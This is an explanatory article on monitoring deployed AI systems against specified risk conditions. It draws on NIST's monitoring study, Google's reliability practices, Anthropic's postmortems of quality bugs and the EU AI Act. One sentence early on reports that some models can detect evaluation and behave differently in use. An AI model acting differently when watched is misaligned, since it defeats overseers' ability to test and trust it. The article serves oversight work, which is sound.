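# Monitoring deployed AI systems against their own specified risk conditions

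## What monitoring after release means

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after people have begun to use it for real work. A hospital can test infection-risk software before using it on patients, and a government office can test a chatbot before putting it on its website. But the patients and questions that come later will differ from the test cases, and the system may handle them worse.

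A provider builds and supplies the system, a deployer uses it on real cases, and the two usually share the monitoring. One company can be both, as when an AI laboratory runs its own chatbot, but often a deployer such as a hospital or an office has the cases while the provider has the model. The system may be predictive or generative. A predictive system returns a score or a category for each case, such as the probability that a patient will fall ill. A generative system produces text, images or computer code, and an AI agent is a generative system connected to other software so that it can also take actions. A risk score can be compared with a single outcome, but a paragraph of advice may be partly right and partly wrong.

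In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a study titled *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The study treats a system as deployed once it enters "at least partial working operation", so a pilot with a few hundred real users already counts. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data gathering. Under this definition, a single field study of how nurses use a risk score would count as monitoring, as would a register of incidents.

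Rao and colleagues give several reasons why testing before release cannot replace monitoring. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which leave out much of what users do. Generative models typically give varying outputs for the same input, so a good answer in a test does not guarantee a good one later. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. A separate NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers one common form of testing, the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Testing and monitoring can inform each other. For example, a failure found in use can become a test for the next version.

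The definition covers one system and the components that interact with it directly, so it also excludes tracking AI's effects on society at large, such as economic trends or the spread of AI models. For example, it includes measuring the share of a country's benefit claimants whom a particular chatbot misinforms, but not counting how many claimants consult chatbots.

### How engineers monitor an ordinary online service

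Engineers monitored software long before they had chatbots to run, and most of their habits carry over. What they chiefly practise is service-health monitoring: measuring whether a system responds, how fast, how often requests fail and how loaded it is. A standard account is Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by Rob Ewaschuk (2016) for the company's handbook on site reliability engineering, the craft of keeping large services running. It recommends that a team able to measure only four things about a service should measure these:

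- Latency: the time the service takes to answer a request.
- Traffic: the demand on the service, for instance requests per second.
- Errors: the rate at which requests fail.
- Saturation: how full the service is, judged by whichever resource is scarcest, such as memory.

Averages can mislead. A web service with an average latency of 100 milliseconds may still take five seconds to answer one request in a hundred, so Google's engineers count how many requests fall into each latency range.

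The signals mean little until someone decides which values are acceptable. A service-level objective sets a target for some measured aspect of the service, as Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines it. The measure is called the service-level indicator and is usually best expressed as the number of good events divided by the number of all events. The error budget is 100% minus the target. In the example in Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with an objective of 99.9% successful requests receives 3 million requests in four weeks. Its error budget is 0.1% of those requests, or 3,000 failures, so an outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half of it.

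According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, developers may keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, many teams halt releases and work on reliability instead. Teams don't aim for 100% reliability because each extra "nine" in the target costs more, and users on an unreliable phone connection would not notice the gain.

A budget of this kind treats every failed request alike, which Google admits is only an approximation. The chapter compares two faults in an application that stores people's contacts. In one, profile pictures sometimes fail to load; in the other, a user sees somebody else's private contacts. Google advises that engineers may rightly take the whole service down while they repair the second fault, even though this lowers measured availability. Service engineers thus already recognise harms that uptime does not measure, but they handle them by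 judgement rather than through the budget.

An alert is a notification that a monitoring system sends for a person to read. The most urgent kind, a page, interrupts whoever is on call. In Google's account of Bigtable, its large internal storage system, a badly chosen measure led to too many alerts. The team had set its objective on average performance, which a slow 5% of requests dragged down. Engineers received so many pages and emails that they spent their time sorting them and, Google reports, often missed the problems that affected users. The team turned off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed the objective while it fixed the underlying faults.

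These chapters are from the handbook's first edition and its companion workbook. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails, which suggests that reliability engineers now look beyond broken parts.

### The vocabulary of right and wrong answers

Checking whether a system's answers are correct requires ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which a person or program compares an output, such as the laboratory result for a predicted infection or the agency's final decision for a chatbot's statement about eligibility. Ground truth is sometimes easy to obtain. For a mobile game's league table, Google suggests feeding in records whose correct results the engineers already know and counting how many come out right, but cautions that the test records must resemble real ones.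 Such a simple check is rarely possible for free-form advice.

When organisations cannot check every output, they use a detector to pick out suspicious ones. The detector may be a simple rule, a second AI model or a team of reviewers. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the event of interest occurs, whether or not anyone notices.

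A hypothetical example shows how prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate combine. Suppose a chatbot called the benefits assistant gives 100,000 answers a day about eligibility for a public benefit, and 2% of them are wrong (the prevalence). A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong answers and misses 400. It also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 correct answers. Staff then have 6,500 flagged answers to review each day, of which about a quarter are wrong, and they cannot tell the true error rate from the number of flags alone.

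### What NIST asked, and whom

Rao and colleagues collected what people who build, run or study AI systems find hard about monitoring them, but did not measure any system themselves. In April and May 2025 their centre held three online workshops: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 attendees through the NIST AI Consortium. They report over 250 participants in total, although these attendance figures add up to 216. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements into themes, alongside excerpts from a literature review that had grown from 23 papers to 87.

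A study of this design can show that a difficulty exists and how the people who face it describe it. Agreement between the workshops and the literature adds some weight, but less than it might, because attendees also suggested papers for the review. The study cannot show how common a difficulty is or how much harm it causes. The team started from papers that its own experts recommended and followed the citations, and it invited the participants in the two smaller workshops. At the large workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, with some overlap. If many of them mention declining accuracy, we still don't know what fraction of systems in use are getting worse.

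The same caution applies to the study's counts by topic. Relatively few quotations and papers dealt with the monitoring of infrastructure. The counts don't show whether this is because engineers have the problem largely under control or because few people who run infrastructure attended. About 24 attendees at the large workshop were from compute providers or hosting platforms.

The centre documented the gaps and passed on practitioners' requests for guidance, but it did not set out to prescribe methods. NIST has since turned to incident handling, but its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work. That document is a November notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants on failures and misuse of "super intelligence".

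### Six kinds of monitoring

The study's most usable product is a classification. Staff drafted it from the first 23 papers, using categories that three language models proposed from the papers' abstracts to help them. The prompt told the models that about six categories should be enough, so the number was chosen partly for convenience. Attendees at the large workshop devised their own categories before they saw the draft, then criticised it, and the team revised it in response. The left and middle columns below follow Rao and colleagues, and the right-hand column applies each category to the benefits assistant.

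| Category | What it measures | Example for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | The share of eligibility answers that are correct this month, compared with launch |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response time, outages |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including transparency and output quality | Whether claimants understand an answer and what they do with it |
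| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Attempts to obtain help with a fraudulent claim |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the office keeps the records that the rules require |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide downstream effects | Whether wrong refusals fall more heavily on one group of claimants |

Uptime and latency fall only under the operational category. The study's examples for that category are how fast a model performs a task on given hardware and how much down time there is. An office that recorded only these two measures would have no data for the other five categories.

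The rows overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Output quality appears under human factors, although a drop in correct answers is also a matter of functionality. Misuse belongs to security, but the study places violations of a provider's terms of service under compliance. Someone responsible for a particular system will find it more practical to start from that system's purpose. Purpose-specific monitoring means measuring whether a system in use meets the conditions set for its intended use, and those conditions may come from several rows.

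Google's reliability engineers count a request as an error if it returns a success code with the wrong content, and Google warns that only end-to-end tests of the whole system can detect such errors. In the same handbook, Google advises tracking correctness for every system, but says that ensuring it is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility, because it often depends on the data more than on the infrastructure.

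## Why a fast, available service can still fail its purpose

Suppose the agency behind the benefits assistant lowers an income limit on 1 April, and nobody updates the document from which the assistant takes its figures. From that day, the assistant tells some claimants that they qualify when they don't. It still answers as quickly as it did in March, the server still logs each answer as a success, and server load is unchanged, so the office's service dashboard doesn't show the problem.

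The general argument for measuring purpose separately runs as follows:

1. Software can compute the usual service-health measures without knowing whether an answer is right. It needs only a clock, a count of requests, the status code that the server attaches to each response, and readings of how busy the machines are.
2. A system can begin to fail at its intended use while all of these measures stay the same.
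3. Service-health measures therefore cannot reveal every failure of purpose, so anyone who wants to know whether a system serves its purpose has to measure that as well.

Two days could have identical service readings even if 2% of the assistant's answers were wrong on one day and 20% on the other. Any rule that uses only those readings must produce the same result for both days. Taking readings more often or in finer detail doesn't help if the new readings also match.

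Service-health monitoring is still necessary, because a chatbot that is offline helps nobody. Some content failures also disturb latency or load, but others don't, so service-health monitoring alone can miss them.

### An objection from reliability engineering

A reliability engineer could object that purpose-specific monitoring is just ordinary monitoring done properly. Google's definition of an error includes wrong content, so a team that follows it already has a service measure that depends on content. Google also tells teams to start from what their users care about instead of what is easy to measure. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops also worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching wherever data is readily available.

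In a worked example of a mobile game, Google counts a response as failed if its status code is in the 500s, the range for server faults, and counts every other response as a success. Over four weeks, the game's servers handle 3,663,253 requests, of which 3,557,865 (97.123%) succeed. Because this measure ignores what the responses contain, the figure would be the same if half of the successful ones were nonsense.

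Google suggests checking the content of the game's league table with test records, and also by working out the right answers independently and comparing a sample. The independent method would probably take more resources, and Google notes that it "assumes that creating such a system is both possible and practical". That assumption is reasonable for a league table, because a second program can add up the scores. For benefit eligibility, the independent answers would have to come from a caseworker or another system that already answers such questions correctly, and an office that had a cheap way to get them would have little need for the chatbot.

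An article from USENIX, an association for computing systems professionals, proposes a way to set objectives for correctness without checking single answers. Its example is a program that simulates coin flips. Nobody can say whether one result of heads is correct, but a program that produces 99% heads is plainly broken. The team therefore sets an ideal rate of 50% and a permitted deviation of 2 percentage points, and it treats the objective as missed when

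|ideal rate − observed rate| > permitted deviation.

A credit-card company could monitor its approval rate in the same way. The method takes little effort and would catch gross failures, but it misses opposite mistakes that cancel out. Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 claimants qualify for the benefit. The assistant wrongly tells 5,000 of them that they don't qualify, and wrongly tells 5,000 other people that they do. It still says yes to 40,000 people, so its rate matches the correct 40 percent even though 10,000 answers are wrong. The article acknowledges that engineers normally cannot measure whether an individual transaction is correct.

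The objection is right that once a team can sort answers into good and bad, it can track them with the same ratios, objectives and error budgets it uses for failed requests. But sorting them requires a way to check their content, which status codes and response times don't provide. Having that check matters much more than whether the team files the results under "errors" or "purpose".

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

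Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of periods when its systems kept answering but answered worse. One of them, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

On 5 August 2025, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first the bug affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that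 once a user's request had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted one another.

A configuration error on 25 August corrupted some output. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The error came from an optimisation meant to make the system run faster.

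The remaining bug affected how Claude picks its words, and it also involved a shortcut for speed. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the more likely ones. The model is too large for one chip, so results from several chips have to be compared. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which could produce different rankings, and the top token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround for a version of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic later switched to an exact method and accepted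 a small loss of efficiency.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as the complaints grew more frequent and persistent. The routing bug's detection delay (the time between the start of a breach and the alarm) was therefore about three weeks. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the routing.

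Anthropic's normal checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. None of them stopped the bugs. The company blames its reliance on noisy evaluations and says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a run affected by a bug can still produce a passing answer. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

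By comparison, an ordinary fault with Claude 4.1 Opus began at 14:30 UTC on 4 September, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude 4.1 Opus* (2025). The company posted a public notice 21 minutes later, and errors were back to their usual level by 15:15. On the same day, Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing bug, which was then 30 days old. It described the routing bug publicly on 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page.

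Anthropic does not report how latency and error rates changed during August, so the case doesn't prove that they stayed flat. If they did change, that didn't lead anyone to the bugs for weeks. The comparison is also a little unfair, since a burst of failed requests is easier to notice than a fault in fewer than one request in a hundred. But faults in the content of responses can start small and persist, which is part of the problem.

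### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, covers a second episode. This time the faults came from three changes to the software around the model, two of which Anthropic had made to reduce latency. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

In February, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with its reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, set to high. Some users waited so long for a response that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks. A team that monitored only latency would have judged the change a success.

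Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the medium setting on Hacker News as the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users. Anthropic made the setting more visible so that people could raise it, but most kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had measured a small loss of quality but misjudged how much its users would mind. If it had set a threshold for acceptable loss beforehand, it might have had to discuss the tradeoff earlier.

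The change of 26 March was meant to make sessions resume faster after more than an hour's pause. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

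The faulty code had passed human and automated review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The end-to-end tests matter to the objection from reliability engineering because Google recommends them for detecting wrong content. They can only find faults in the situations they reproduce, and this fault occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic calls that a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones.

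The repeated deletions did increase one technical measure, server load, because they prevented the servers from reusing stored work. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An engineer who noticed the extra load could have suspected a fault, but would still have had to discover that the agent was losing its reasoning. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

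On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep Claude's final responses to 100 words unless the task required more, and the text between its actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran. One poor result among many can arise by chance, although that is less likely when two models show the same drop.

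The table sets out the dates from both episodes, with the ordinary error spike for comparison.

| Fault | Began | How Anthropic found it | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | User complaints; investigation from late August | 4 September; later on some other companies' platforms |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Same investigation | 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Same investigation; further user reports about Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |
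| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | User complaints soon afterwards | 7 April |
| Repeated loss of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | User complaints, then over a week's search | 10 April |
| Limits on length | 16 April 2026 | Broader evaluation during the investigation | 20 April |
| Ordinary error spike | 4 September 2025, 14:30 UTC | Public notice at 14:51 | 15:15 |

### What users' reports can and cannot do

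In both episodes, users noticed the problems before Anthropic's own evaluations detected them. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 account that the people who sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

Some users built their own measures. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports that a heavy user had Claude itself analyse 6,852 saved session files. The number of files the agent read per edit fell from 6.6 in early February to 2.0 in mid-March, and the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The trade site InfoQ attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes*. These indicators are specific to the agent's purpose, because a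 programmer wants it to look at code before changing it, and a latency chart would not show whether it does.

The analysis is much weaker on causes. Reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before the first of the changes that Anthropic later admitted. The user also went from running one to three simultaneous sessions in February to running five, ten or more in early March, which may have altered the work. The document attributes the drop to a reduction in the model's thinking, which it links to a setting that hid the thinking from view. bcherny replied that the setting changed only the display, and pointed to a switch on 9 February that let the model determine how long to think. An indicator like this can show that behaviour has changed well before anybody agrees on the cause.

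Complaints also produce false alarms. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Simon Willison (2025) considered one of Anthropic's notices from the first episode worth recording because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. The notice confirmed that Opus 4.1 had given degraded answers for 56.5 hours in late August. A provider that fully investigated every complaint would waste a lot of effort, which helps to explain Anthropic's slow start.

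Programmers are also unusually likely to notice a decline in quality, because bad code tends to fail while they are working with it. Even they may miss a decline when nobody reads the intermediate work. InfoQ quotes a user who warned that in automated pipelines a drop in quality goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". The benefits assistant's users are even less likely to notice, since a claimant who is wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never apply, and so never learn of the error. An office that relied on complaints could take far longer than Anthropic did to discover a problem.

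### How averages dilute a fault

The 2025 routing bug also shows why an overall quality score can miss a serious fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of answers normally fail and that 30% fail when a request reaches the wrong server. The rise in the overall failure rate is

share of requests affected × (failure rate when affected − normal failure rate).

If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall failure rate rises by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 percentage points, from 10% to 10.16%. Among 100,000 requests, that is 160 failures on top of the usual 10,000. If 16% are affected, the rate rises by 3.2 points, which adds 3,200 failures per 100,000 requests.

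A team that grades 1,000 randomly chosen answers would probably miss the smaller rise but would notice the larger one, since chance typically shifts a measured rate of 10% by about one percentage point in a sample of that size. Anthropic's bug went from the first level to the second within a month, so a team using this test would have had little evidence of it until the final days of August.

The average doesn't show how badly individual users were affected. Because of the sticky routing, 20 requests in a row from one user could go to a wrong server. On the same assumptions, about six of them would fail instead of two. That user would have good reason to complain even though the overall score looked normal.

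The remedy is to measure groups of requests separately. If engineers graded 100 answers from the misconfigured servers, they would expect about 30 failures instead of the usual 10. But they have to think of dividing the requests by server type, when they could just as easily divide them by model, program version or session idle time. If they compare enough groups, some will look bad by chance.

An evaluation can also miss a fault completely. If engineers test a separate copy of the system that never misroutes a request, the affected share in the formula is zero, so the measured rise is zero too, however badly real users fare. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. In 2026 it found a similar gap, because many of its own staff were using a test version of Claude Code, and it promised that more of them would use the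 exact public version.

### The two kinds of monitoring compared

Thresholds for performance and for purpose are also set differently. Google lets a team base its first objective on current performance if it has nothing better, so the game with 97.123% successful requests starts with an objective of 97%. Current performance would be a poor guide for a condition about purpose. If the benefits assistant misinforms 2% of claimants at launch, that doesn't make 2% acceptable. Somebody has to decide how much a wrong answer harms the claimant and how many wrong answers the office may give.

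The repairs differ as well. In a USENIX example, a card company's business staff accidentally delete some of the rules for approving applications. The servers are healthy, so restarting them would not help. To fix the outdated income limit, the office would have to correct the document, then find and notify the claimants it had misinformed.

| | Service-health monitoring | Purpose-specific monitoring |
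|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Response time, failed requests, demand and load | Whether outputs and their use meet the conditions for the intended purpose, such as the share of correct eligibility answers |
| Who can judge it | Software, from clocks, counters and status codes | A person or system able to check the content, such as a caseworker, or a comparison with the real outcome |
| How soon the truth is known | Usually within seconds or minutes | At once for garbled text; after weeks or months if it depends on an agency's final decision; sometimes never |
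| Where the threshold comes from | What users will tolerate, what more reliability would cost and, as a starting point, current performance | The harm that a failure does, the law, and commitments by the provider or deployer |
| What response follows | Restart, add capacity or undo the latest release | Undo the change or correct the source, then put right the affected cases; if necessary, restrict or stop the use |

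## What makes a risk condition specific enough to monitor

Suppose the office that runs the benefits assistant wants to monitor whether the assistant serves its purpose, and writes in the project plan that "answers should be accurate". On Friday a manager asks whether the assistant met this requirement that week. One colleague says no because she found a wrong answer, while another says yes because nearly all the answers were right. Both readings of the requirement are reasonable, so more data would not settle the disagreement.

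A specified risk condition is a written statement that an event must not happen, or may happen only so often, and it is specific enough to check against live data. The table illustrates its seven parts with an invented predictive system.

| Part | What it settles | Example: infection-risk software in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and population | What the system is for, and for whom | Warning nurses about infections in adults after surgery |
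| Harmful event | What counts as a failure | A patient develops an infection and the software gave no warning |
| Indicator | The quantity that staff measure | The share of infected patients who had no warning |
| Threshold | The value at which a response is due | More than 20% |
| Time window | The period that each measurement covers | One calendar month |
| Source of evidence | Where the ground truth comes from | Laboratory results |
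| Response and owner | What happens next, and who must do it | The head of infection control puts the ward back on manual checks within a day |

If part of a risk condition is missing, somebody can fill it in after seeing the results. For example, a hospital with no fixed time window could answer a bad month by quoting the average for the year. If the condition doesn't specify a response, the measurement may not lead to any action. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in NIST's workshops found it unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly.

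The indicator is only evidence about the condition, because the condition covers every patient or every answer and staff often measure only a sample. An office that allows 2% of answers to be wrong might therefore act when its sample shows 1.7%, in case the true rate is higher.

### From "answers should be accurate" to a 2% ceiling

The office can replace its vague requirement with a requirement that, in each language served, no more than 2% of eligibility answers are materially wrong in any week. Each phrase settles a choice that someone could otherwise make later, in whichever way made the results look best.

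The phrase "eligibility answers" specifies which answers count toward the error rate. Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers a day about eligibility and 60,000 about opening hours and forms. If 3,000 of the eligibility answers are wrong, the error rate is 3%. If the office also counts the 60,000 easy answers, all of them correct, the rate drops to 1.9% without any benefit to claimants.

"Materially wrong" defines the harmful event. The office could call an answer materially wrong if a claimant who relied on it would make a wrong decision about a claim, such as not applying for money she is entitled to. A misspelled street name would not count. Omissions are harder to classify. For example, an answer may state the income limit correctly but leave out that full-time students cannot claim. The office could count this as an error only if the claimant had mentioned being a student. The office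 will need a page of such examples so that different caseworkers grade the same answer the same way.

The phrase also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. If the assistant wrongly tells someone that she qualifies, she wastes time on an application but will probably discover the mistake, whereas a claimant it wrongly turns away probably won't. An office that considers wrong refusals much worse should set a separate, lower limit for them.

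With a limit of "no more than 2%", the office accepts harm from up to 2,000 materially wrong answers a day, or 14,000 a week. The assistant would almost certainly breach a limit of zero every day, and staff would soon stop responding. Someone has to be willing to defend the limit, so the office should record why it chose 2%, including how much a wrong answer harms a claimant and how many cases its staff could put right.

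A risk condition that limits the error rate "in any week" can catch a short bad period that a yearly average would hide. If 1% of answers are wrong in 50 weeks of the year and 20% in the other two, the average for the year is 1.7%. The condition still needs to define "week", which could mean Monday to Sunday or any seven days in a row. If the limit is 2% and a fault raises the error rate from 1% to 3% for six days, starting on a Friday, each of the two calendar weeks contains three bad days and averages 1.9%. Both weeks pass, although the worst seven consecutive days average 2.7%.

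"In each language served" means that the limit applies to each language separately. Suppose 98% of the answers are in English and 1.5% of those are wrong, while the remaining 2% are in Polish and 20% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 1.9%, which would pass even though one in five Polish answers misleads the claimant. The office could also measure error rates by age or disability, but weekly rates are less reliable for smaller groups. With 50 answers a week, a single error reaches the limit, so the office may need to measure such groups over a longer period.

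The sentence still lacks a source of evidence and a response. The office could add that caseworkers grade a random sample of answers in each language every Monday against the current rules. If the result crosses the threshold, the service manager must switch off eligibility answers in that language by the next working day and send claimants to the telephone line. Caseworkers then look for people the assistant misinformed.

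### Four things that resemble a condition

A drift alert notifies staff when the system's inputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers, have changed, whether or not the change does harm. If many claimants asked about a new winter payment in January, an alert on the inputs would go off even if the assistant answered every question correctly. When the agency lowered its income limit on 1 April, claimants could have kept asking the same questions, so an alert on the inputs would have missed the change. Drift alerts help staff decide where to look, but they don't define what is unacceptable.

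A filter can block a single output immediately, such as an answer containing another person's national insurance number, while a weekly measurement can't. But counting the blocked answers doesn't show whether the filter missed any. An office whose condition is that no answer may disclose another claimant's data might enforce it with a filter and check a sample of delivered answers to see whether the filter works.

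The assistant might answer 490 of 500 benchmark questions correctly. Its error rate is then exactly 2% on those questions on the day of the test, but this doesn't measure its error rate for this week's claimants or under the rules that changed on Tuesday.

An incident report describes one event after it has happened, often in detail that an error rate can't provide, but it doesn't show how often such events occur. Twelve reports of wrong answers in a week could mean the system made 12 errors or 14,000.

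### Absolute ceilings and relative limits

The 2% ceiling is absolute. The office could instead have set a relative limit, such as allowing each new version an error rate at most one-tenth higher than the previous version's. A relative limit is easier to agree on, because nobody has to decide how many wrong answers are tolerable, but it allows a slow decline. If the assistant starts at 2% and ten successive versions each use the full allowance, the error rate ends at 5.2% even though every version has passed. Comparing each version with the launch version prevents this but assumes that the launch version was good enough.

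The office would do better to keep the absolute ceiling as its condition and use the comparison with caseworkers to decide how to respond to a breach. A complicated change in the law makes questions harder for everyone, so if caseworkers on the telephone line also make more mistakes, the assistant may not have deteriorated. If the caseworkers are wrong 5% of the time and the assistant 3%, switching the assistant off would send claimants to a worse source of advice.

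Comparisons of averages can also hide who bears the harm. An assistant that does better than the telephone line on average could still do much worse than the line in Polish. The same problem is familiar from automated vehicles, which might be judged only on whether they cause less harm overall than human drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, by Philip Koopman and William Widen, discusses what is "safe enough". The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes the paper as covering law, ethics and equity as well as risk metrics.

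Some teams seem to have neither kind of limit. Rao and colleagues list "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" among the gaps in monitoring whether systems work as intended. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the technical gaps that can put a system in breach of the EU's AI Act. One is "threshold underspecification", in which a team measures something but has set no absolute level that the system must reach. A target such as "better than baseline" counts as a gap on its own, and so does a threshold that covers only the model and not the whole system. Two experts found this gap in three of the nine AI systems in the test set, and three others had no live monitoring of accuracy. Nine systems are too few for an estimate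 of how common either gap is. A team can fix the first by setting a threshold, but fixing the second requires collecting live data. Developers of the most capable models can also lack thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one safety framework 0% for quantitative thresholds on its risk indicators.

### Where conditions come from

Risk conditions start from what a system is for. The AI Act's definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are helpful even for systems outside the EU. The Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", which is very different from response time. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, the technical documentation and even the sales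 material. If the provider's brochure says the benefits assistant can answer in Polish, those answers are part of its purpose, and the office has a good reason to monitor them separately.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk condition therefore needs to name a harmful event, which covers severity, and set a threshold for how often that event may occur. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A provider that wrote conditions only for the intended purpose would not cover such misuse.

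Risk conditions can also come from the deployer's legal duties, contracts and past complaints. The chemical and process industries have long had to define risks specifically enough to monitor them. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends developing indicators of major-accident risk from a list of 30 criteria, including that an indicator should have a causal link with the risk and that it may be tied to a concrete action. RIVM also notes a conflict between companies, which need indicators tailored to their own plants, and regulators, which need indicators general and unambiguous enough to use across companies. The EU has recently had to choose between these aims.

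### Article 72 of the EU's AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product covered by existing EU safety rules listed in Annex I, or because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it continues to comply with Chapter III, Section 2. That section contains the main requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

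Waiting for complaints or logging uptime would therefore not be enough. But Article 72 contains no indicators or thresholds; it requires a monitoring plan and lets the provider decide what goes into it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), written while the Commission still planned a template for February 2026, notes that little was known about the monitoring plan beyond its scope and some general recommendations.

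The original Act would have filled part of this gap. It required the European Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of its elements (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* shows the old and new wording together). In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that obligation. The Commission must now publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the template is voluntary and the change is meant to give providers the flexibility to tailor monitoring to their organisation.

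The change fits the argument that conditions depend on purpose, since a single form could hardly serve both a recruitment tool and a medical device. But a binding list could have required every provider to state, for example, its thresholds and who responds to a breach. Without one, a provider can more easily write a long plan that omits both, and authorities will find it harder to compare plans.

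Researchers have begun to offer substitutes. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into questions for providers of recruitment software. The monitoring questions cover the metrics, how often staff check them, the role of people, corrective action, and feedback from users and incident reports. These topics match several parts of a specified condition, but a provider could answer every question without committing to a number.

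The dates are confusing, because the EU postponed the requirements but not the duty to monitor compliance with them.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, which covers Article 72 |
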